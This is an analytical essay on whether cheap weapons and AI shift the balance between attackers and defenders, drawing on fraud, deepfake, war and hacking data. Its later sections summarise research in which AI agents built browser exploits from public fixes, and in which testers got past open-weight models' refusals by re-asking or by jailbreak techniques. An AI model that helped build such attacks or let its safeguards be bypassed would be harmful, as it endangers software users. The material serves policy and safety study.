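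In Britain, losses from scams that trick people into making bank transfers fell slightly, from £460 million in 2023 to £451 million in 2024, even as voice cloning became cheap. They then rose 12% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, according to the trade body UK Finance. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims, up to £85,000 per case, which gives them a reason to spend money on spotting suspicious transfers.

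Banks are a good place to stop fraud because the money usually passes through one, however the criminal persuaded the victim. Software can flag a pensioner's transfer of her savings to a new account without any information about the phone call that prompted it. Cryptocurrency weakens this defence because payments are hard to reverse.

### Sexual fake images

Making a convincing fake sexual image of a classmate once took hours and some skill with photo-editing software. With a "nudify" app, anyone can do it in a few minutes from an ordinary photograph. Hacking and fraud can fail at several stages, such as breaking into a network or getting a payment past a bank, but a fake image can do harm as soon as someone shares it, sometimes even when everyone knows it is fake.

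In 2023 more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had made and shared such images of them. A court later sentenced 15 minors to a year's probation. Unlike most of the crimes in the historical record, this one did not require much determination or technical skill. People may act on a passing impulse when an attack takes almost no effort.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, identified 13 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The charity sees only what its analysts find or the public reports, so better searching could explain part of the rise. But it is unlikely to explain most of a 265-fold increase in one year, especially as AI video tools improved so much in the same period.

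In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports connected with AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. But Bloomberg found that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned material it collected for training AI and found known abuse images in it. Those reports concern training material rather than fake images made with AI, so the three totals do not measure the growth in fake images.

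Surveys give a better idea of how many young people this affects. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, found that 15% of high-school students had heard of a sexual fake of someone connected with their school in the 2023–24 school year. Several students may have heard of the same incident, so this isn't the share who were victims. In a later survey by the child-safety group Thorn, about 6% of young people said someone had made such an image of them. That survey may have missed victims who never found out or were too ashamed to tell anyone.

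Adults are targets too. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The estimate was based on a sample of 20,000 images and included milder ones, such as pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. But it shows how quickly sexualised images can multiply when a popular service lets its users make them.

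Victims can do little to protect themselves. They can't install a fix, and a teenager can hardly avoid being photographed. Websites can recognise copies of an image that someone has already reported, but this doesn't catch new fakes. An American law passed in 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images, including fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request, but a whole school may have seen them by then.

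The European Union has targeted the tools instead, and since 2 December 2026 its AI Act has banned AI "nudification" apps and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, the European Commission announced. Lawmakers added the ban through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July. A ban on these apps hurts few honest buyers, so regulators don't have to separate legitimate users from criminals, as they do with dynamite, which miners use.

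The ban can't stop someone from running an open-weight model on a home computer, and such a model is perhaps a few months behind the best closed ones. But running one takes more effort than opening an app. If many of the people who make these images are schoolchildren acting on impulse, even a small obstacle could prevent a good deal of harm. Finding out whether it does will take at least a school year of consistent surveys.

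### Where harm rose fastest

| Harm | Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | Payments worldwide | $1.25 billion (2023) | $814 million (2024) | Down 35% |
| Internet crime, mostly fraud | Losses reported to the FBI | $16.6 billion (2024) | Nearly $21 billion (2025) | Up about 26% |
| Sexual fakes of children | AI videos the Internet Watch Foundation found | 13 (2024) | 3,440 (2025) | 265 times as many |

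Sexual fakes grew by far the fastest, though from a very low base. The ransomware figures end before the AI-assisted attacks that Anthropic described, so they can't show whether those attacks increased payments.

The order roughly matches how far defenders could automate their work. A hosting company can patch many websites in a day, and insurers can require their customers to keep backups. A bank's software can stop a suspicious payment, but it will also delay honest ones, so the bank has to be selective. Automatic defences against a new fake image mostly begin after someone has seen and reported it. With only three cases, the match could be a coincidence, and making fake images also became easier much more suddenly than breaking into a network did.

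Hacking is probably the harm these figures are most likely to understate. A fraud victim usually notices that the money has gone, and an image can humiliate someone only if other people see it, but a spy tries to leave no sign. Dream learned of the Chinese campaign only because it found the attackers' own files.

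## Whether history shows a general rule

The historical cases range from the Musket Wars, which emptied whole districts of New Zealand, to cheap DNA sequencing, which led to no visible rise in attacks. Perhaps the dramatic cases are exceptions, and new technology seldom makes attackers much stronger for long. The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argues the boldest version of this view in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023).

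His main evidence is a graph of war deaths per person from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies a lot but has almost no long-run trend. People died in wars at about the same rate in 1640, when he pictures them fighting with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and bombers. He thinks anyone who expects AI to be different has to show why.

Tabarrok finds the same stability in hacking. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers haven't taken over the internet. The estimate of roughly $500 billion a year in cybercrime losses supports him, since that is less than 0.5% of world output. But the estimate leaves out what companies spend on security, and nobody outside governments knows how much spies steal.

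Defenders also got the cheap computing. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) similarly argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that as AI training gets cheaper, small groups can build models that only rich companies could build before, but the rich companies can build still better ones and use them for defence. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that this defence may not work in biology, where even a better model might not be able to stop an attack.

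### Attackers who also have to defend

Tabarrok's explanation, which he calls underdeveloped, is that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker needs good security. If a new technology makes attacking easier, everyone gains as an attacker and loses as a defender, so the balance of power may barely change.

This fits New Zealand after about 1830, when Ngāpuhi faced neighbours who also had muskets. It fits West Africa badly, because Asante's rulers could keep guns out of the north while raiding it. It also doesn't cover the person Tabarrok's critics worry about most, someone who wants to destroy the world with a germ. Wei Dai replied to Tabarrok that such a person has nothing to defend.

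In a later essay, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, Tabarrok gives a reason that doesn't depend on attackers having anything to lose. Defenders spend more when more is at risk. Accurate rifles let an assassin shoot a president from half a kilometre away, and the Secret Service responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any defence that worked and cost less than the carrier.

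This is a good argument about presidents and carriers. But a death rate can stay flat because defenders keep spending more to stop it from rising, as the Americans did against roadside bombs, and that spending is part of the harm. Some victims, such as teenagers in fake sexual images, have no defence they can buy. Readers of the essay also objected that defenders need time to adjust, so a sudden change could ruin them first.

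### How much the war graph can show

The figures behind the graph come from a catalogue of conflicts by the political scientist Peter Brecke. According to Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023), he tried to count the deaths of both soldiers and civilians, whether from fighting, disease or hunger. The record is patchy for the distant past and outside Europe. Brecke calls the catalogue unfinished and thinks it could grow by 20% or more.

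Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked* gives a yearly rate of about 2 deaths per 100,000 people in both 1400 and 2000, but 150 during the Thirty Years' War and 200 during the Second World War. Because the rate varies a hundredfold, a new weapon could have a large effect without producing a visible trend.

War deaths are hard to interpret because a few enormous wars account for most of them. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, their sizes followed a power law, in which the chance of a war falls slowly as its size grows. His estimate implies that about 30% of the wars above any given size in this range will be more than ten times that size.

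Clauset tested whether the decades after 1940 were unusually peaceful. Those decades had five large wars, or one every 12.8 years, compared with one every 6.2 years between 1823 and 1939. He simulated many histories in which the risk of war never changed, and 62% of them had a stretch at least that peaceful. The calm would have to last about another century before he could rule out chance. If it is this hard to detect a halving in the rate of large wars, a doubling caused by a new weapon could probably go unnoticed for decades too.

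Clauset's results also give Tabarrok some support, because he concludes that if the causes of war changed after 1945, they can't have changed dramatically. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports that other researchers have found a possible break around 1950, though one study also found possible breaks in the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. A break around 1950 would fit Orwell's guess that the atomic bomb would end large wars, but it would be the effect of an expensive weapon.

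Dividing deaths by population also matters, because the same rate means more deaths in a larger population. The world had perhaps 400 million people in 1400 and six billion in 2000, so a rate of 2 per 100,000 means about 8,000 deaths in 1400 and 120,000 in 2000. The rate is the right figure for a person's chance of dying in a war. It is less suitable for measuring how much damage a weapon lets people do because, as Clauset notes, there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to the world's population.

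### Why deaths don't measure the balance

Even a perfect count of deaths would measure the offence-defence balance poorly. Ben Stewart, another of Tabarrok's readers, pointed out that castles favoured defenders until cannon could break their walls, and that machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders again in the First World War. Those changes decided who won and how armies fought, but the death rate doesn't reveal them.

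Making attack easier could raise or lower deaths, depending on how easy it was to begin with. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. When defence is much easier than attack, they stay at peace and spend little on arms. When attack is much easier, wars are likely but short and small. States do worst in between, where they need large armies to deter each other and any war that breaks out is large.

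Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, prefers to look at territory, which is closer to Glaser and Kaufmann's definition of the balance. Four countries now control about 30% of the world's land, while the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago surely held less than 1%. This suggests a long shift toward conquest, but weapons can't explain all of it, because roads, writing and tax offices also help a government hold a large territory.

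Cullen's more important objection is that a brief advantage can be enough for one people to conquer another, and the conquered people gain nothing if the balance recovers fifty years later. An average over six centuries can be stable even though some of the societies in it did not survive. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands are an example, since mainland Māori had largely stopped conquering one another by the time two groups invaded the islands in 1835.

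Cullen also thought the worst wars were getting deadlier, but said a reader's analysis had moved him significantly away from that view. He was right to be less confident, because there are so few giant wars to compare.

### What one person can do

The balance between states could hold steady while individuals become much more dangerous. One of Tabarrok's readers, Marcel D, thought it obvious that fast-firing guns let a lone killer murder far more people, but gave no figures.

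The rate of fire did increase. By Hoffman's figures, a French soldier with a flintlock in 1750 managed about two successful shots a minute. In Las Vegas in 2017, one man fired more than 1,000 rounds in about ten minutes, some fifty times that rate, and killed 60 people.

Guns are not the deadliest thing a lone attacker can use, however. These are some of the worst attacks that one person carried out:

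| Year | Place | Means | People killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | School in Bath, Michigan | Explosives | 44 |
| 1955 | Airliner over Colorado | Dynamite | 44 |
| 1982 | Villages in Uiryeong, South Korea | Guns and grenades | 56 |
| 2003 | Subway in Daegu, South Korea | Petrol | 192 |
| 2011 | Oslo and Utøya, Norway | Bomb and guns | 77 |
| 2015 | Airliner over the French Alps | Deliberate crash by the co-pilot | 149 |
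| 2016 | Nice, France | Truck | 86 |
| 2017 | Las Vegas | Semi-automatic rifles | 60 |

*The totals leave out attackers who died.*

A list of famous attacks isn't a fair sample, because it selects cases by their outcome, which Geddes warns against. But it does show that one person could already kill dozens of people a century ago. The deadliest attack on the list needed only petrol, which had been cheap for generations. Better guns let gunmen kill more people but didn't raise the maximum for lone attackers in general.

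The timing also fits poorly with a simple link between access and killing. American civilians could buy the AR-15, a semi-automatic rifle, from 1964. As of 2024, the five deadliest mass shootings in modern American history had all happened since 2007, and the killer in one of them used only pistols. Something besides the weapon must have changed, and imitation is a likely explanation. Mass public shootings also account for less than 1% of American gun murders.

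Marcel D was therefore right about guns, but the number of deaths has stayed small compared with war. The change couldn't have shown up in the war graph anyway. Brecke's catalogue leaves out conflicts with fewer than 32 deaths in a year, according to Our World in Data's *Notes on five sources of the world conflict death rate since 1989* (2018), and most lone attacks kill fewer people than that. Even a hundred attacks as deadly as Las Vegas in one year would add only about 0.08 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide.

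### When both sides try harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe offer a way to predict when a cheaper tool will help attackers and when it will help defenders. Their model of software flaws is simple enough to work through. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them separately, each unit of effort finds one flaw, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed:

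*usable flaws = flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws the defender has missed*

If both sides make the same effort, the result is as follows.

| Effort by each side | Attacker finds | Defender misses | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 30 | 30 | 70% | 21 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 80 | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort gives the attacker more to use. Past the halfway point, the defender has fixed so many flaws that the attacker keeps finding ones that are already fixed. An AI tool that made both sides ten times as productive would help the attacker if they began at 5, but the defender if they began at 10.

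The model assumes that the attacker and defender find flaws independently. If both used the same AI tool and found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would have none to use at any level of effort. Some overlap seems likely, since Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying PHP flaw on the same day. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that programmers add no new flaws during the search. If programmers add them faster than the defender can find them, the defender never reaches the bottom row.

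The most important assumption is probably that fixes reach everyone. If half of all computers never install them, which is roughly what Cisco Talos expected for vulnerable PHP systems, the attacker can use every flaw it finds on those machines. The average number of usable flaws per computer then rises from 9.5 in the top row to 37.5 in the middle and 50 at the bottom, so more effort on both sides now helps the attacker at every step.

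The two sides may also make unequal efforts. If an attacker's effort rises to 50 while the defender's stays at 10, the attacker has 45 usable flaws. A small firm with an old server is in roughly the defender's position.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give conditions sufficient to produce the same rise and fall in other kinds of attack. Fully covering a point must stop any attack there. The defender must eventually have the resources to cover every point fully, and until then the attacker must be able to find gaps. Overall success must also depend on success at the separate points, so that an attacker who fails at all of them fails altogether.

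A warship firing interceptors at missiles probably doesn't meet these conditions. If each interceptor works 80% of the time, two missiles get through when each side fires ten, and 20 get through when each side fires 100. The ship can't close the gaps by packing interceptors together because they would collide, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover and stop several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

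They leave the study of germs for later work. Another of Tabarrok's readers, Chris Said, doubted that vaccines could protect people fully, because a world where many people can make new viruses might need hundreds of vaccines.

Tabarrok's stable averages are compatible with this model. Each weapon and each pair of opponents has its own curve. If some weapons are on the rising part and others on the falling part, their effects could roughly cancel in a world total, even though people facing a weapon on the rising part would be worse off.

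### Easy bombs and lucky survivors

The record might also be stable only because nobody has yet invented the weapon that would disrupt it. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks that humanity can't put a ball back, and that it hasn't drawn a black one yet because "we have just been lucky".

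Nuclear weapons are Bostrom's main example. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he couldn't have known how hard a bomb would be to build. Physics made it hard, not anything governments did. If it had been easy, Bostrom expects people would have destroyed many cities, because among billions of people, some would do it out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

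Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first changes how it governs itself. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a halving of the world economy for more than ten years. The necessary changes would be policing that can stop almost any individual and a reliable way for countries to solve common problems. Bostrom claims that it would be unreasonable to be confident the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

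The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't rule out a substantial risk. If the risk were 1% every year, the world would still have had about a 44% chance of avoiding one for the 81 years to 2026. That outcome would be surprising, with a chance below one in 20, only if the yearly risk were above about 3.6%. Experts disagree about how lucky the world has been. Bostrom cites one estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the risk was always very low.

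History is also harder to learn from when a disaster would leave nobody to study it. Everyone who looks back on history belongs to a civilisation that survived, however dangerous its past was. If extinction were impossible on 100 planets and had a 90% chance of happening on each of another 100, civilisations would survive on about ten of the dangerous planets. Historians there would find no extinction in their past, just like historians on the safe planets. This is an observation-selection effect, in which the way evidence reaches us excludes some possible outcomes.

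Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. In the example, 100 of the 110 surviving planets are safe, so a historian who knew how the planets had started out could reasonably feel reassured. John Leslie imagined a prisoner whose entire firing squad misses. The prisoner could never have observed anything else, but has good reason to suspect that the squad missed on purpose. Others reply that if survivors were bound to find a clean record, they can't infer from it which kind of planet they live on.

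The selection effect is strong only for extinction or something close to it, so it affects much less of the historical record than people sometimes suppose. No quantity of muskets, dynamite or drones would have killed everyone who could record the deaths, so the death counts for those weapons are as reliable as their sources. Even a catastrophe that met Bostrom's threshold of 15% dead would leave 85% of people alive to record it.

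Survivors can also learn from smaller events. If a germ that could kill everyone were easy to make, less deadly ones would probably be easy too, and somebody would likely have used them. The rarity of small germ attacks is therefore some evidence about large ones. It is weak evidence about a weapon that nobody has invented, or one that only a few governments could build. Gwern, another of Tabarrok's readers, noted that fewer than ten countries have been in a position to consider the most extreme nuclear weapons. Billions of other people never had that choice, so their good behaviour isn't evidence of what people would do if they had it.

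### The cases side by side

The last column of this table grades how well the evidence separates the weapon's effect from everything else that was changing.

| Case | Violence | State power | Defence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron weapons | Unknown | Larger states | Unknown | Weak |
| Bow in western North America | Little overall change in California | Perhaps larger societies | Unknown | Weak |
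| Handguns in Europe | Homicide fell | Rose where rulers could tax | Bans leaked | Fair |
| Muskets in West Africa | Probably rose | Rose near the coast | Access stayed unequal | Fair |
| Muskets in New Zealand | Rose sharply, then fell | No central state until 1840 | New forts and wide ownership, in about ten years | Fair |
| Dynamite | Small rise, except where order collapsed | Rose | Detectives and reform, over decades | Fair |
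| Kalashnikov | Rose near the Mexican border, small link to civil war | Mixed | Gun control worked in places | Good for Mexico, weak for rebels |
| Chemical and germ weapons | Very few attacks | Little change | Mostly untested | Weak |
| Roadside bombs | Rose | Fell for occupying armies | Costly and temporary | Fair |
| Cheap drones | Rose | Fell in Mali, mixed elsewhere | Temporary | Fair |
| Rented hacking | Rose, though ransoms fell in 2024 | Little change | Backups and arrests helped | Fair |

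Orwell's rule that cheap weapons favour ordinary people holds up poorly as a general law. States ended up larger or stronger after iron, the European musket and dynamite came into use, and guns in West Africa helped rulers near the coast. Orwell mistook the price of a weapon for the full cost of power, which also included paying for an army, so cheaper muskets gave the most help to people who could already pay for one.

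The rule holds better when the weaker side can fight near home against an enemy that has to travel, as in Iraq, Afghanistan and Mali. Foreign help also mattered in Mali, as it did in the American Revolution, one of Orwell's examples. The American rebels had French money, gunpowder and warships as well as muskets. Orwell's other example, the French Revolution, gave way within fifteen years to the rule of Emperor Napoleon, whose conscripts also carried muskets.

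Under a narrower version of the rule, revolts succeed more often after a weapon becomes cheap, until a defence against it spreads. This version remains unproven. The spread of the Kalashnikov should have been its best test, but the weaker side had already been winning more often for a century before then. Mali fits so far, but its rebels began using drones only in 2023, and its army may still find a defence.

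## Where AI matches the earlier cases and where it differs

How much we can learn about AI from the earlier cases depends on which features they share. The most obvious difference is that AI's cost is falling faster, although the usual figures for that fall don't measure the cost of doing harm.

### How fast the cost is falling

The price of English pistols fell by 70% relative to wages and materials over 150 years, or about 0.8% a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computing needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability has been falling about sixfold a year as developers find better methods. At that rate, it would fall by 70% in about eight months.

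Ho and colleagues combined the results of many tests into a single score for each model. To estimate how much extra computing raises that score, they compared models within families, each built by one developer using the same methods but different amounts of computing. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. Only three families had enough data, with four models in each, and the results differed so much that the computing needed to reach a given score could be anywhere from not falling at all to falling fiftyfold a year.

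*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the computing needed falls threefold a year. It also reports that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Even at the threefold rate, the computing needed would halve in less than eight months, so AI is getting cheaper far faster than the pistol did unless the true rate is near the bottom of Ho's range.

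Neither the pistol figure nor the AI figure measures the full cost of causing harm. The price of a pistol leaves out powder, practice and the risk of execution. The AI figure concerns what a developer spends on training, but an ordinary criminal uses a model that somebody else has paid to train, so his main computing cost is running it.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* came closer to measuring an attacker's cost. It compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that came out five months later. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. Some of that gap comes from the companies' pricing rather than technical progress. A criminal also has to find victims, collect the money and avoid arrest, and cheaper computing helps less with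 those steps.

Speed matters most because defences take time to build. Suppose a hospital needs two years to replace its old software, and the computing needed to train a model that can break into that software falls sixfold each year. By the time the hospital finishes, training such a model would take a thirty-sixth as much computing. Māori tribes took about ten years to adapt to the musket, but the musket hardly changed in that time.

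### Copies without factories

The Kalashnikov spread widely only after the Soviet Union's allies built factories for it, and buyers paid far less for handmade copies than for factory-made ones. By contrast, a copy of an AI model works exactly as well as the original and costs almost nothing to make. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone with enough storage can keep a copy.

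How quickly a new ability becomes available in this way depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by taking an open model's score on a general index and looking up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI, made a similar comparison for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

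| Source | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Ergo (Amazon, US) | 6 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | 6–7 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | 4 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | Nearly 7 |

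The gap in hacking seems to be wider than the general one, though the measures differ. It isn't clear that either gap is steadily closing. The hacking lag AISI measured in 2026 was shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had found through most of 2025. On general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. All these figures compare publicly available models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

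Downloading a model is easier than running it, since the largest models need expensive servers. This obstacle is temporary. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

The more important limit is that somebody has to publish the weights. Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon each chose to publish theirs, much as Khrushchev chose to share the Kalashnikov, but they could keep their next models private.

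### Advice for people who lack the skill

The bow and the handgun reduced the skill needed to use a weapon, but people with dynamite still needed to know how to build a reliable bomb and work out why the last one had failed. AI may supply that kind of expertise, which remained scarce after most earlier collapses in weapon costs.

Felix Choussat argues in *AI and Cheap Weapons* that free expert advice from AI matters most for weapons where lack of expertise is the main obstacle. A nuclear bomb would still require a huge industrial plant to enrich uranium. Some private groups can afford a biological laboratory, so their main remaining obstacle is lack of expertise. Hacking requires little besides expertise and a computer.

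Choussat goes too far in applying this to Aum Shinrikyo. He thinks better technical help would have made the cult's weapons many orders of magnitude deadlier, but by his own account, the cult had once made much better sarin than it used in the Tokyo subway. It destroyed the plant after a spill because its leaders feared the police would notice. An AI adviser might have prevented some of the cult's mistakes, but the cult would still have had to work in secret.

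The large laboratory trial of 2025 also found no clear benefit for novices in completing the whole process, though the models of 2026 give better advice. AI could therefore differ most from earlier weapons in expertise, but the evidence for this is much stronger for hacking than for biological weapons.

### One tool for attack and defence

Unlike a Kalashnikov or dynamite, a general AI model can help with tasks as different as hacking, fraud and laboratory planning, and its abilities tend to improve together. Ho and colleagues found that, on tests with plenty of data, one overall score per model explained about 71% of the variation in results on average. A developer who makes a model better at ordinary programming is therefore likely to make it better at hacking too, even if no one wants that.

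The same breadth helps defenders. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owners repair them, whereas nobody could use dynamite to stop a dynamite bomb. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders before anyone else had a comparable model, and that they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

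Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, point to a precedent in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. For years, anyone has been able to download free automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems than attackers do.

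That precedent is encouraging about hacking, but we can learn little from it about other harms. Even if a better model designs a vaccine faster, somebody still has to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. Because AI can be misused in so many ways, banks, hospitals, schools and DNA suppliers may also all need new defences at once, whereas in 1883 the British government could concentrate on explosives.

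### Tools that carry out the attack

A timer let a Fenian leave before his bomb exploded, but people had to do everything up to that point. An AI agent can do some of the planning and most of the work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 and Mozilla's web browser, Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes some time before it sends the update to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks that could steal saved passwords from anyone who opened a malicious page.

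The attack succeeded against six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 in computing for each. Even people who installed every update immediately would have been vulnerable, because the update that would stop the attack did not exist yet. Unlike a musket ball, which hits one person, a finished attack of this kind can be reused on any number of people until that update arrives. Mozilla could reduce the danger by releasing the update sooner.

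Agents also reduce the need for accomplices, any of whom might be a police informer. An attacker who runs a model on his own computer avoids that risk. Using a closed model is much riskier, because the company that runs it may be watching.

Agents are still unreliable in long attacks. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open model, on a 32-step simulated break-in that Mythos Preview had sometimes completed. GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, on average, and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. If open models keep trailing by only a few months, they may soon get past this point.

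### What a developer or government can still control

Gun licences and explosives laws could restrict who bought a weapon, but the seller had no control over it after the sale. A company that keeps an AI model on its own servers is involved every time someone uses it. AISI explains that the company can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban a customer or withdraw the model, but permanently loses these options if it publishes the weights.

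Monitoring also has drawbacks. Criminals can lie about what they are doing, as hackers did when they posed as a security firm to Claude. Honest users have to trust a company with their medical questions, business plans and private documents, which is much more information than a gun licence requires.

Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but the refusals are easy to get around. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI got around the refusal by asking again. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the technique, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI's experience with DeepSeek also suggests that open-weight models' refusals are easy to bypass.

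Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the omission removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Someone with the weights could also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

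Staged release, in which trusted users get a model before the public does, does not require permanent secrecy. Anthropic gave defenders early access about five months before it judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong hacking abilities. Defenders found 10,000 flaws in that time, but each flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it.

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to plutonium, because training a leading model takes enormous numbers of them. This chokepoint weakens as training methods improve. If training a model with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips today, developers with better methods could later train a model with the same ability on fewer, even if the chips themselves didn't improve.

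| Years from now | Chips needed if the requirement falls threefold a year | Chips needed if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 460 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 77 |

An inspector could easily find a building with 100,000 chips in it, but 77 chips would fit in a small room. To keep the ability rare, a government would have to watch more and more owners of ever smaller collections of chips. Choussat describes a similar problem with synthetic drugs, where police find fentanyl harder to suppress than heroin because its makers can use common industrial chemicals. Chip controls also do nothing about a model that its developer has already published.

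California and New York have chosen a lighter kind of control. California requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours once its law takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Reporting could give researchers the consistent counts that historians of muskets and dynamite lack, though it doesn't stop attacks. Developers can report only what they know about, so the counts will probably miss most misuse of models that people run themselves.

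Governments have also tried to control dangerous knowledge. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. The law that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. Around the same time, the American government treated encryption software as an arms export and investigated a programmer for releasing it, while protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that courts and officials later undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

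Encryption is a favorable example for opponents of control because it mostly protects people. A model able to help someone start an epidemic could do far more harm, so the failure of the encryption rules is only weak evidence that restricting such a model would be a mistake. But the episode shows how hard it is to stop people from copying software.

### Tank or musket

Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, applied Orwell's rule to AI in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (Stanley, 2025). When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he thought it looked like a tank, because only a few giant companies had the money, data and expertise to build such a model. By August 2025 he was less sure, because more companies could build models, open models were approaching the best, and smaller ones could do useful work on a person's own computer. He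 hoped AI might turn out to be more like a musket.

Stanley proposed watching whether training stays very expensive, whether people can run good models on their own machines, and whether open models continue to thrive. By late 2026 the last two supported the comparison with the musket, since home computers could run models with the previous year's abilities and the best open model was only about three months behind the leading models. The evidence on training costs is less clear because, as Pilz and colleagues argue, cheaper methods also help the richest companies stay ahead.

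Perhaps the Kalashnikov is a better comparison than either. A village blacksmith could make a simple gun, but training a leading AI model takes far more resources than any village has. Ordinary people have good open models because a few large companies give them away, just as rebels had Kalashnikovs because governments handed them out. People who depend on suppliers like these have less power than people who can make the weapon themselves.

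There is a good case that AI will strengthen governments more than rebels. Cheaper muskets most helped rulers who could already pay for armies, and cheap AI may most help governments that already have police, cameras and tax records. Informers and detectives were expensive, so even a harsh government could watch only some of its people, but software can read everyone's messages. Stanley thinks language models are already increasing the use of AI in communications and video surveillance.

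AI could also make rulers less dependent on other people, as Hariri and Wingender think modern weapons did. If software does the work of censors, analysts and drone pilots, a ruler needs even fewer loyal people and has less reason to bargain with everyone else. Rebels gain little from AI if the government can use it to identify them before they meet.

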